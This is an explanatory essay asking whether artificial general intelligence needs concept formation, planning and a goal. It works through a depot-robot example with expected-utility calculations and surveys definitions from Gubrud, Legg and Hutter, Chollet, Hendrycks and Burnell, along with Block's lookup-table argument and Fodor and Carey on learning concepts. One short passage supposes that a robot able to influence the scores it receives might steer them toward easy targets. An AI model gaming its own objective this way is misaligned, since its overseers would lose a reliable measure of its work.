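# Does Artificial General Intelligence Require New Concepts, Planning and a Goal?

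## What are the three capacities, and what would it mean for AGI to need them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as broadly capable as a human. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how intelligent it is, using the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else. Accounts of AGI often list three capacities that such a system must have: forming concepts that nobody gave it, planning, and judging how good the results of its actions would be. People disagree about whether AGI needs any of these, and about whether a system could have all three without a fixed goal.

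The disagreement became hard to ignore on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. It is unclear which definition he had in mind. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing, and when asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered with the phrase "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

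Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but his September post did not mention that benchmark, as Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. On an earnings call in August, Huang had called the AGI milestone senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

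Neither man named a test or a threshold, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins its assessment with that omission. Without one, even Astra's excellent benchmark results cannot settle whether it is AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, says she does not believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by.

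Musser's interviews provide another example. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of AGI research, has been using Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago, with the first large language models. They could agree on everything Astra can and cannot do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because Goertzel's complaint counts against the claim that it is only if AGI needs a creative spark. So we have to settle what AGI requires before we can judge whether Astra qualifies, and to do that we first need to define some terms.

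### A robot in a parcel depot

A robot that carries parcels from a conveyor belt to a depot's loading bays might store a short record of each parcel: its type (envelope, tube or box), its weight and its bay. Such a record is a *representation*, an internal state or structure that stands for something and that the system uses in reasoning or action. A dent in the robot's casing might also be a trace of a parcel it once dropped, but the dent represents nothing because the robot doesn't use it.

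The quickest way to the bays is up a ramp. Now and then a box slides off the robot's tray on the slope and breaks. The boxes that fall contain bottles of liquid, and the load shifts, but the accidents look random in the robot's records because these boxes have the same sizes and weights as the boxes that don't fall. Then the robot compares the force readings from its arm and finds that in every box that fell, the weight kept swinging for a second after the arm stopped lifting. From then on, the robot marks each box as "shifting" or "steady" and uses the mark when it chooses a route.

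No engineer supplied that category. In the plainest sense, it is a *new representation*, one that the system did not already have and forms for itself. A sceptic could reply that the robot already had the force readings and has only divided them into groups. This objection has some merit, though how much depends on how strictly one defines "new".

The robot also stores figures for what tends to happen when it acts, such as how long each route takes and how often a given kind of box falls. These figures make up its *world model*, a representation that predicts the results of each action. A world model can be as simple as a column of probabilities and need not resemble a map or a film of the future.

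*Planning* is choosing actions by comparing their predicted outcomes. To plan, the robot needs *outcome evaluation* as well as a world model, meaning it must rank or score the predicted outcomes by some standard. Its world model can predict a one-in-five chance of a fall, but whether that chance is too high depends on how bad a broken parcel is.

### Two routes, with numbers

Suppose the robot has picked up a shifting box and can take either the ramp or the service lift. The ramp is always quick enough to catch the van, but shifting boxes fall there with probability 0.2. Nothing falls in the lift, but it often has a queue, so the box catches its van with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves on a later one.

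The robot gives 10 points to a parcel that arrives intact and on time, 4 to one that arrives intact but late, and −20 to a broken one. The standard way to combine scores with probabilities is *expected utility*:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the robot takes the action, and U(o) is the outcome's score, or utility. The Σ means adding up the products over all the possible outcomes. The world model supplies the probabilities, and the standard of evaluation supplies the scores.

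For the ramp this gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 8 − 4 = 4. For the lift it gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 7 + 1.2 = 8.2.

| Route for a shifting box | Intact, on time (10) | Intact, late (4) | Broken (−20) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Lift | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 8.2 |

The robot takes the lift, but without the concept of a shifting box it would have taken the ramp. Suppose one box in ten is a shifting one and steady boxes never fall. A robot that cannot tell them apart knows only the overall rate of falls, which is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. It scores the ramp at 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−20) = 9.4 for any box, which beats the lift's 8.2, so it sends every box up the ramp. With the concept, it sends steady boxes up the ramp, where they always score 10, and shifting boxes to the lift, where they average 8.2. Its overall average rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8.2 = 9.82.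 The concept adds an average of 0.42 points per box, even though the wheels, the arm and the score for each outcome are unchanged.

The scores can change while the concept and the predictions stay the same. If the parcels are newspapers, a late one may be as worthless as a ruined one, so on-time delivery scores 10 points and anything else scores 0. For a shifting box, the ramp then scores 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the lift scores 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robot takes the ramp.

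Expected utility is one of several standards for evaluating outcomes. A very cautious robot might compare only the worst thing that could happen on each route. It would send even an unmarked box to the lift, where the worst outcome scores 4, although the ramp has a higher expected utility. That robot still evaluates outcomes, so whether a general system must evaluate outcomes is a separate question from whether it must use expected utility to do so.

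### Rules, inputs and goals

The robot does not have to do this arithmetic itself. An engineer could do it in advance and install the result as a single rule: take shifting boxes to the lift and everything else up the ramp. A rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next is a *policy*. The robot that calculates also has a policy, because its calculations produce an action for each thing it observes. The robot with the installed rule has a policy but does no planning.

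On an ordinary day, an observer couldn't tell the two robots apart. Then the staff lay a rubber mat on the ramp, which lowers the chance that a shifting box falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The ramp now scores 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5, slightly better than the lift. The planning robot switches to the ramp once its world model contains the new figure, while the other robot keeps queueing for the lift until somebody rewrites its rule.

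The robot can get its scores in more than one way. The dispatcher might send them each morning with the parcel list, one set for medicines and another for newspapers. The robot is then a *goal-conditioned system*, which receives its goal as an input, so the goal can differ from task to task. Or the manufacturer might write one set of scores into the robot at the factory and intend that nobody, including the robot, ever revise them, which makes the scores a *fixed goal specification*.

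A *final goal* is what a system pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The robot recharges its battery every night only because it can't deliver parcels with a flat one, so charging is a means. For the robot with the factory scores, the final goal seems to be getting parcels to their vans. The goal-conditioned robot is harder to describe. One could say that it has no final goal, just an input that changes daily, or that its final goal has always been to do whatever the day's scores favour. As long as the robot only carries parcels, this is mostly a difference in wording. The difference would matter if the robot could influence which scores the dispatcher sends, because a robot whose final goal is to do whatever the scores favour might have a reason to seek scores that are easy to satisfy.

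### What "need" can mean

People who argue about whether AGI must plan often have different claims in mind. In the depot example, suppose a *general sorter* is a machine that can handle any parcel in any depot as well as a skilled human. This definition covers only performance, so a robot that looked up the right action in a gigantic table, with one row for every possible situation, would meet it. Planning is therefore not part of what "general sorter" means, so it is not *necessary by definition*.

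A depot with 40 doors, each open or shut, has 2⁴⁰ possible arrangements of doors, or about 1.1 trillion. An engineer who filled in one row of the table per second would need roughly 35,000 years, even if the table left out the parcels. Suppose there is no shortcut, and the only machines anyone can build for the job predict and compare as they go. Then planning is *necessary in practice*, meaning that no feasible system could be general without it, even if the definition doesn't require it. In that case, "a general sorter must plan" is true as a claim about what can exist, though false as a claim about what the words mean.

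Conversely, planning can be necessary by definition but unnecessary in practice. Suppose training can compress the table into a compact network that maps observations directly to actions without comparing outcomes, and that sorts as well as any human in every depot. Suppose also that the depot owner's contract defines a general sorter as a machine that handles any parcel *by comparing the predicted results of its routes*. Under that contract, the network is not a general sorter, however well it performs.

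The two claims require different arguments. One working machine that sorts everything without planning would refute the claim about practice. The claim about the contract can't be refuted by any machine, so the only question left is whether the contract's definition is sensible.

A lot of what people say about AGI concerns evidence for it rather than either kind of necessity. If the robot finds the best routes within an hour of arriving at a depot it has never been in, that is a good sign of generality, because few narrow machines could do it. But it isn't a requirement, since a robot that took a week might be just as general, and it isn't proof, since somebody might have loaded the floor plan beforehand.

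Suppose 60% of general robots and 1% of narrow ones pass this one-hour test. A pass would multiply the odds that a robot is general by 60. A failure would only cut those odds to about two fifths of what they were, because 40% of general robots also fail. If the capacity were a requirement, however, a robot that certainly lacked it could not be general.

The ten-item list by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage makes most sense as evidence of this sort. One item, according to Roytburg, is to write an Oscar-caliber screenplay. Hardly any human can do that, and nobody concludes that the rest of us lack general intelligence. According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage counted success on at least eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, so a system could fail at the screenplay and still meet that standard. Huang's billion-dollar company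 would also work better as a sign than as a requirement, because so few people have founded one.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. If he is right, evidence of generality will have to come from many tests together, and none of them will necessarily list what generality requires.

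### Three ways to separate a goal from abilities

*Separability* is the question of whether a system's abilities are independent of its goal. It has three senses, and the robot example illustrates each one.

The goal can be swapped if the dispatcher can replace the medicine scores with the newspaper scores and the robot still recognises boxes and predicts falls as well as before.

The goal can be absent if the robot can still predict what would happen on each route after someone deletes the scores, although it no longer prefers either.

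The robot can keep the same goal through years of learning new concepts if it still ranks outcomes by the scores it was built with.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A robot might accept any set of scores but be unable to learn or predict anything without one to work towards. The depot robot example may also make swapping scores look too easy, because its engineers kept them in a separate file. A system that acquires its abilities and aims in the same training may have no such file to replace.

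Persistence has its own difficulty, which can arise even if nobody changes the file. The factory scores give 10 points for a parcel that arrives "intact", and they date from when the robot distinguished only envelopes, tubes and boxes. It has since learned that some boxes have bottles inside. One day it delivers a box on time and with the cardboard unscratched, but every bottle inside has broken.

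## Which definitions of AGI ask for these capacities?

Anyone who defines AGI can make planning necessary by including it in the definition, but most people who have defined AGI left it out.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could do nearly any job in an operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Acquiring knowledge is a weaker requirement than forming a new concept, since a machine can learn that a certain bridge is closed using only concepts it already has. The complexity requirement is odder, because it would exclude a machine that did everything a brain does with simpler parts.

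Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same phrase independently, and Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin made it the title of a 2007 book. They describe AGI as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solving complex problems in many contexts, and learning to solve problems it knew nothing about when it was built. Self-understanding seems to require at least a representation of the system itself. It is unclear whether "self-control" means that the system controls itself in pursuit of a goal or only that nobody else controls it.

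OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI by results, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, a survey of the assumptions behind AGI definitions, class this as a definition by economic value. Only the word "autonomous" might imply a goal, but the depot robot that follows an installed rule is also autonomous in the sense that it works unsupervised. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, adopt a similar definition for the research organisation RAND and say that it stresses measurable task performance over autonomous goal-pursuit. They also warn that a shared definition would not end arguments about when AGI will arrive, because people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

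In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, a six-level scale from "No AI" to "Superhuman". According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, they deliberately graded what an AI can do instead of how it does it. The tasks include learning new skills, but the researchers did not specify which tasks a general system must manage, or how many, so the scale leaves open whether planning is required.

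François Chollet, the creator of the ARC benchmarks, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A robot given a depot's floor plan in advance might sort parcels better than one that worked out the plan in an hour, but only the second has shown intelligence in Chollet's sense. His definition therefore takes into account how a system acquired a skill, but doesn't specify what happens inside the system as it learns. According to the AGI Society, the organisation behind the benchmarks warns that even saturating ARC-AGI-3, its interactive test, would not show that a system is AGI.

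### Definitions that name the capacities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does include planning. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains worth 10% each, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. The domain of on-the-spot reasoning includes planning, induction (discovering the rules behind a phenomenon), and inferring an unstated classification rule from feedback. The robot that worked out which boxes were "shifting" did something similar.

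Under this definition, only a score of 100% counts as AGI, so a system that cannot plan is not AGI. But the score is a poor guide to whether a system can plan, because a system that failed every reasoning task could still score 90%. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%, with seven of the ten points for reasoning and none for storing long-term memories.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) gives the most demanding definition, under which an AGI is a non-biological system "capable of the unbounded creation and improvement of explanatory knowledge". Explanatory knowledge accounts for what a system observes by proposing mechanisms that it does not observe. Thomas argues that to create such knowledge without limit, a system must be able to change its *hypothesis space*, the set of explanations it can consider, and to create, modify and delete its own objectives. By this argument,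 a system that could never revise its goal would not be AGI, however capable it was.

Thomas presents these definitions as conventions, not discoveries, but he gives a reason for avoiding definitions that refer to current human tasks. Prehistoric humans certainly had general intelligence, but they would have failed at most of today's economically valuable work, so they would wrongly fail the Charter's standard. A defender of the Charter could reply that prehistoric humans would have learned the work if taught. That seems right, but then the ability to learn is what makes them general, and the Charter doesn't mention it.

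The table also includes Legg and Hutter's formula from *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and the framework from Burnell and colleagues, which both need a longer explanation. "No" in the table means only that the definition does not include the capacity, but a system might still need it in practice.

| Definition | New representations | Planning | Outcome evaluation | A goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | No, only new knowledge | No | No | No |
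| Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) | No, though some representation of itself | No | Unclear ("self-control") | Unclear ("self-control") |
| Legg and Hutter (2007) | No | No | No, the environment supplies the reward | Yes, to maximise reward |
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | No | No | No | No |
| Chollet (2019) | No, only new skills | No | No | No |
| Levels of AGI (2023) | No, only new skills | No | No | No |
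| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Partly, through induction | Yes | Implied by planning | Only the goals of the test tasks |
| Thomas (2025) | Yes | Implied by choosing actions to meet objectives | Yes, as criticism of its own ideas | Yes, and the system can rewrite it |
| Burnell and colleagues (2026) | Yes, as concept formation | Yes | Implied by planning | Only the goals of the test tasks |

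### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent and the environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The agent's *universal intelligence* is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, defined only as a policy that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment, μ, likewise gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The sum, Σ, includes every environment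 whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

In an example with just two environments, a 5-bit program describes a guessing game and a 15-bit program describes a chess-like game. (Real programs would be longer.) The guessing game has a weight of 1/32 and the chess-like game a weight of 1/32,768. A specialist that earns all the reward in the chess-like game and 0.1 in the guessing game scores about 0.0032. A generalist that earns nothing in the chess-like game and 0.6 in the guessing game scores about 0.019, or six times as much. This is roughly why Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very low universal intelligence.

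The formula has no term for how the agent gets its reward. Another of their examples, a playground slide, shows this. In cycle *k*, an agent at the bottom can rest, for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb, for no reward. From the top it always slides down in the next cycle, which earns 2^(−k), where *k* is now the number of that next cycle. An agent that considers only its next reward rests forever and collects 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/16. An agent that looks two steps ahead climbs whenever it can and collects 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Planning earns more reward here, but an agent that predicts nothing and follows the rule "always climb" also collects 1/3, so V is the same for both climbers.

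No rule that simple would do well in every environment, and planning may be the only feasible way to do well in so many. If so, planning would be necessary in practice, though the definition still wouldn't require it.

Legg and Hutter do require a goal. They allow that an agent without one might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical effect. This argument is about what we can measure, so it doesn't show that intelligence without a goal is impossible. The agent's goal is always to get reward, but what earns reward differs between environments. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal that may only want treats, while the trainer decides which tricks earn them.

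Such definitions rest on what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the *instrumentality thesis*, the idea that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent happens to have. One could instead count the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing as part of intelligence. They regard choosing between these views as a value judgment, because it depends on whether people want machines that only serve or that can also object.

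The weights are also open to dispute. Nobody can compute K exactly, which makes a practical test hard to build, as Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Legg and Hutter chose the weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That objection matters because, with equal weights, the specialist would have beaten the generalist by 1.1 to 0.6.

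### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Legg also worked with Burnell and others on the 2026 framework, which starts from psychology instead of mathematics. It divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

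Burnell and colleagues list concept formation under learning and define it as abstracting the key features of objects, events or ideas to form categories and concepts. They list planning under executive functions, alongside inhibition and cognitive flexibility. But they judge what a system accomplishes and not how, so concept formation is awkward to test. A depot robot whose engineers had installed the category of shifting boxes at the factory would score as well as the robot that discovered it. A tester could tell the two apart only by using a kind of box that the engineers hadn't prepared for.

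The evaluation protocol addresses this problem. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks, each of which isolates a particular ability. The tasks should be private, so that the answers cannot have been in the system's training data, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. For each faculty, they calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms. This produces a profile with ten entries and no overall total, so a high score in reasoning cannot make up for a low score in memory.

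Burnell and colleagues say that a system that falls below the human median on even one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further scrutiny before drawing any conclusion from that.

They write that a system that lags behind humans on one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. This is close to true by definition, because they chose the faculties to cover human cognition. Their claim about how such a weakness would affect performance in practice is a hypothesis. They expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks with many steps, but they say that researchers still have to demonstrate such links. They also think some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter for artificial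 systems.

A profile can also hide weaknesses in planning and concept formation. Suppose the average person scores 60 on each part of executive functions, while a system scores 95 on inhibition, 95 on flexibility and 20 on planning. If testers average the parts, which Burnell and colleagues describe as the simplest approach, the system scores 70 and beats the average person on executive functions although it can barely plan. Concept formation is one of six kinds of learning, so a low score on it could be hidden in the same way. Burnell and colleagues also find large gaps in the existing benchmarks for some faculties, including learning.

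They leave creativity out of the ten. People usually call a product creative if it is both new and good, but judging what is good is subjective, and novelty and quality are arguably just features of intelligent behaviour in general. Some ingredients of creativity, such as producing many distinct ideas, appear under cognitive flexibility. Goertzel's complaint that GPT-6 Astra lacks a creative spark would therefore not count directly against the model here.

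The faculties also exclude *propensities*, which are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, such as how readily it takes risks and how well its behaviour fits human values. Two systems could therefore have identical profiles and pursue opposite goals. Burnell and colleagues consider propensities critical to deciding whether to release a system, but under their framework a system's goals don't affect how general it is.

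### Tests without an agreed definition

In September 2026, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, none of which is generally accepted. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had evaluated Astra directly on some of the other tests, including the Lovelace Test, for which the Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. This gap matters because the Lovelace Test directly concerns new ideas. To pass, a system must originate something that its designers cannot explain through its design, which a judge cannot determine from the result alone.

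Within days of the claims that AGI had arrived, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society points out that Astra may not be able to do alone what several systems achieve together.

### The machine that looks everything up

Philosophers have long asked whose intelligence an impressive answer displays. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that behaves intelligently but, he argued, has no intelligence. He was arguing against a version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

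In Block's thought experiment, programmers write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random a recorded conversation that begins with it and prints the second line. When the judge types again, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them. It can answer whatever the judge types. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its answers belongs to the programmers.

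The machine would even seem to learn. If the judge explains a card game invented that morning, the machine plays it correctly for the rest of the hour, because one of the recorded conversations contains that explanation followed by sensible moves. No test within the hour could reveal that the machine has formed no concept of the game.

The table would list far more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He also describes a smaller design, a branching tree with one reply to each thing the judge might type. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree still ends in 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

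Block argues that such a machine only has to be logically possible, even if it could never exist, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. His argument works against the view that intelligent behaviour is intelligence, but it has much less force against the view that, among machines people could actually build, only intelligent ones behave this way.

The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. One could therefore exclude the table by requiring that a system behave sensibly without such an explosion. But as Block notes, this is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adds it has accepted his main point. He also doubts that the condition would separate brains from tables, because human brains may only postpone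 the explosion for long enough to get by, and a cleverly compressed table might do the same.

Others object that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent". He replies with the case of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until we find out how he does it. Ordinary usage already distinguishes intelligence from performances that only copy somebody else's, so Block seems right that he hasn't invented a new meaning.

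Legg and Hutter accept the conclusion that Block finds absurd. If a gigantic table succeeds in a huge range of environments, they do not care how it does so. The table's finite size hardly matters either. The total reward in each environment is at most 1, so the reward an agent can expect from later cycles eventually becomes negligible. A table that copies a brilliant agent's choices for long enough can therefore come as close to that agent's score as anyone likes.

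They concede that a single success can mislead. In one example, a man offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and you get each note by answering "yes". Unknown to you, he will shoot you if you say "yes" to the thirteenth. A sensible player would keep saying "yes" and die, while one who failed to notice the pattern might say "no" and live. They propose averaging over many environments so that luck evens out. However, no amount of averaging would expose the lookup table, because its success doesn't depend on luck.

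Even if Block is right, his argument doesn't support the claim that AGI must plan or form concepts. He shows at most that one kind of processing rules out intelligence. He insists that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could be fully intelligent, and he says only that his machine lacks a certain "richness", which may be related to general principles of learning and problem solving.

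Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give a good reason to keep human-like processes out of the definition of AGI. Whether a machine needs such processes to match human results is an empirical question, and it is bad practice to settle such questions by definition. The same reasoning counts against including planning.

Inner processes still matter as evidence. A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers is a small version of Block's machine, and one that could actually be built. It does answer the benchmark's questions correctly, but its score predicts little about other tasks. This is why Burnell and colleagues want private tasks, and why they add that automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning, which is a point about how a system gets its answers. Block's complete table would already cover every task. Real systems always face some unfamiliar ones, so knowing whether they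 plan or look things up helps to predict what they will do next.

### Is there a general intelligence to define?

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," and she calls AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan." She argues that different problems call for different abilities that can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners because their minds are changing so fast. She thinks similar limits apply to machines.

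If she is right about the conflict, a system may have to give up some of its ability to form new concepts in order to plan better, or the reverse. This would be a problem for a definition that demanded as much as possible of both. It is less of a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who require only what a well-educated adult can do, because adults manage a fair amount of each. It is also unclear whether a machine would face the same conflict, since engineers could perhaps build it with a separate fast learner and stable planner.

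Her argument seems strongest against the idea that a single faculty lies behind all intelligent behaviour, but none of the definitions in the table needs that idea. Even Υ, which is a single number, only adds up performances, as a decathlon score adds up results from ten events that may draw on different talents.

Someone still has to choose which abilities to test, and psychology alone doesn't determine that choice. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than its actuators. The coffee test, usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A system that matched an educated adult in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains but had no body would be AGI by their definition, yet it would fail the coffee test because it couldn't enter the home.

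## What makes a representation new?

Thomas defines AGI so that it has to form new concepts, and so do Burnell and colleagues. Starting with his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a new concept. If he was right, the requirement is either impossible to meet or weaker than it sounds.

Fodor gave a short version of the argument at a symposium that Niyogi and Snedeker (2005) record in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*. It has three steps:

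1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about it and test them.
2. Nobody can learn a *primitive* concept in this way. A primitive concept has no definition in terms of other concepts, so the learner would need the concept itself to state the hypothesis.
3. Most concepts are primitive.

It follows that people do not learn most of their concepts.

The claim that most concepts are primitive rests on a long record of failed definitions. For example, "to cover with paint" fails as a definition of "to paint", because an explosion in a paint factory can cover the bystanders with paint without painting them. Fodor thought that nearly all attempts to define words failed like this, except for technical terms such as "prime number".

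By 2005 Fodor no longer thought he needed that claim. "Bachelor" has an obvious definition, an unmarried man. But to learn the concept by testing hypotheses, you have to consider whether bachelors are unmarried men, and if you can think about unmarried men, you already have the concept. The evidence only changes how confident you are in the hypothesis. Fodor called this *belief fixation*, to distinguish it from learning a concept.

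The sceptic who says that the depot robot merely divided its force readings into groups is making Fodor's point. The robot had to be able to describe boxes whose weight kept swinging before it could check whether those were the boxes that fell.

Fodor allowed that people might acquire concepts without learning them, much as a duckling imprints on its mother, so he did not conclude that we are born with every concept we will ever use. In 2008 he suggested that a person learns a stereotype, such as what a typical dog is like, and that the brain then produces the concept without reasoning.

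### Learning without hypotheses

Jean Mandler, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, answered Fodor at the symposium by denying that concept learning has to be hypothesis testing. A newborn has no concepts in which to state a hypothesis, so babies must begin in some other way. She thinks they notice patterns in how things move and redescribe them in about sixteen innate spatial terms, such as "container" and "contact". To the baby, an animal is something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. But the baby builds "animal" out of terms it had from birth, so a follower of Fodor could say the baby was able to express the concept all along.

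In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), the psychologist Susan Carey accepts that most everyday concepts are primitive. She denies both that all learning is hypothesis testing and that learners can build new concepts only by logically combining old ones.

One of Carey's examples is the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. The stars that mark north change over thousands of years, so evolution is unlikely to have given the bird a fixed picture of them. The nestling watches the sky turn and stores the pattern of stars around the point that stays still. When researchers made a planetarium's sky turn around a different point, the birds later steered by that point. The bird never compares candidates for north, so Carey doesn't count this as hypothesis testing. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, object that the bird may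 have a concept of the north star from the start and only need to learn where the star is.

Carey's kangaroo example is harder to dismiss. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can immediately form a concept of that kind of animal by storing what it looks like and assuming that some hidden cause makes the whole kind alike. The concept doesn't require a definition, because later experience could overturn anything the person believes about kangaroos, even the belief that the first one they saw wasn't a mutant raccoon.

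Both mechanisms work because the resulting representation already has an evolved role. The bird has evolved to use a representation of north, and people have evolved to use representations of kinds of object. A general system would also need concepts whose role was not set in advance. Carey thinks people acquire some of these through a slower process that she calls *Quinean bootstrapping*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree that people can learn new primitives but think bootstrapping is several processes rather than one.

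### How a child learns what "seven" means

Carey's main example of bootstrapping is counting. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), she argues that babies have innate concepts of objects, agents and approximate number. They can keep track of up to three things at once, with a mental symbol for each thing but none for "three". Their sense of approximate number is too imprecise to tell ten from eleven. Toddlers also learn words such as "a" and "some", but none of these abilities lets them represent exactly seven.

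American middle-class children learn to recite the number words soon after they turn two, but at first the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c". They then learn that "one" means one, and treat the other number words as if they all meant "some". They work out "two" seven to nine months later, then "three", then "four". They come to understand how counting represents number a year and a half to two years after they first recite the list.

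In Carey's account of that last step, the recited list is a *placeholder structure*, a set of symbols whose only meaning at first is their order. The child also remembers a model for each set size from one to four, along with its word. When she counts three toys, she ends on "three", the word she already uses for a set of that size. This coincidence leads her to match the list to the models, so that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one thing to the set. She assumes the same holds for the rest of the list, so "seven" comes to mean exactly one more than "six".

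In 2012 Steven Piantadosi and colleagues showed that a program could learn to count in a way that fits Fodor's description of learning. As Carey describes it, the program started with the list of number words, concepts for sets of one to four, and some tools of logic. It tested more than 11,000 combinations of these against examples and found a rule that calls itself. For a set with one member, the rule gives "one". For a larger set, it takes a member away, applies itself to what is left, and gives the word that follows the result on the list. For three toys, the rule takes away two, gets "one" for the toy that remains, and moves two words along the list to "three".

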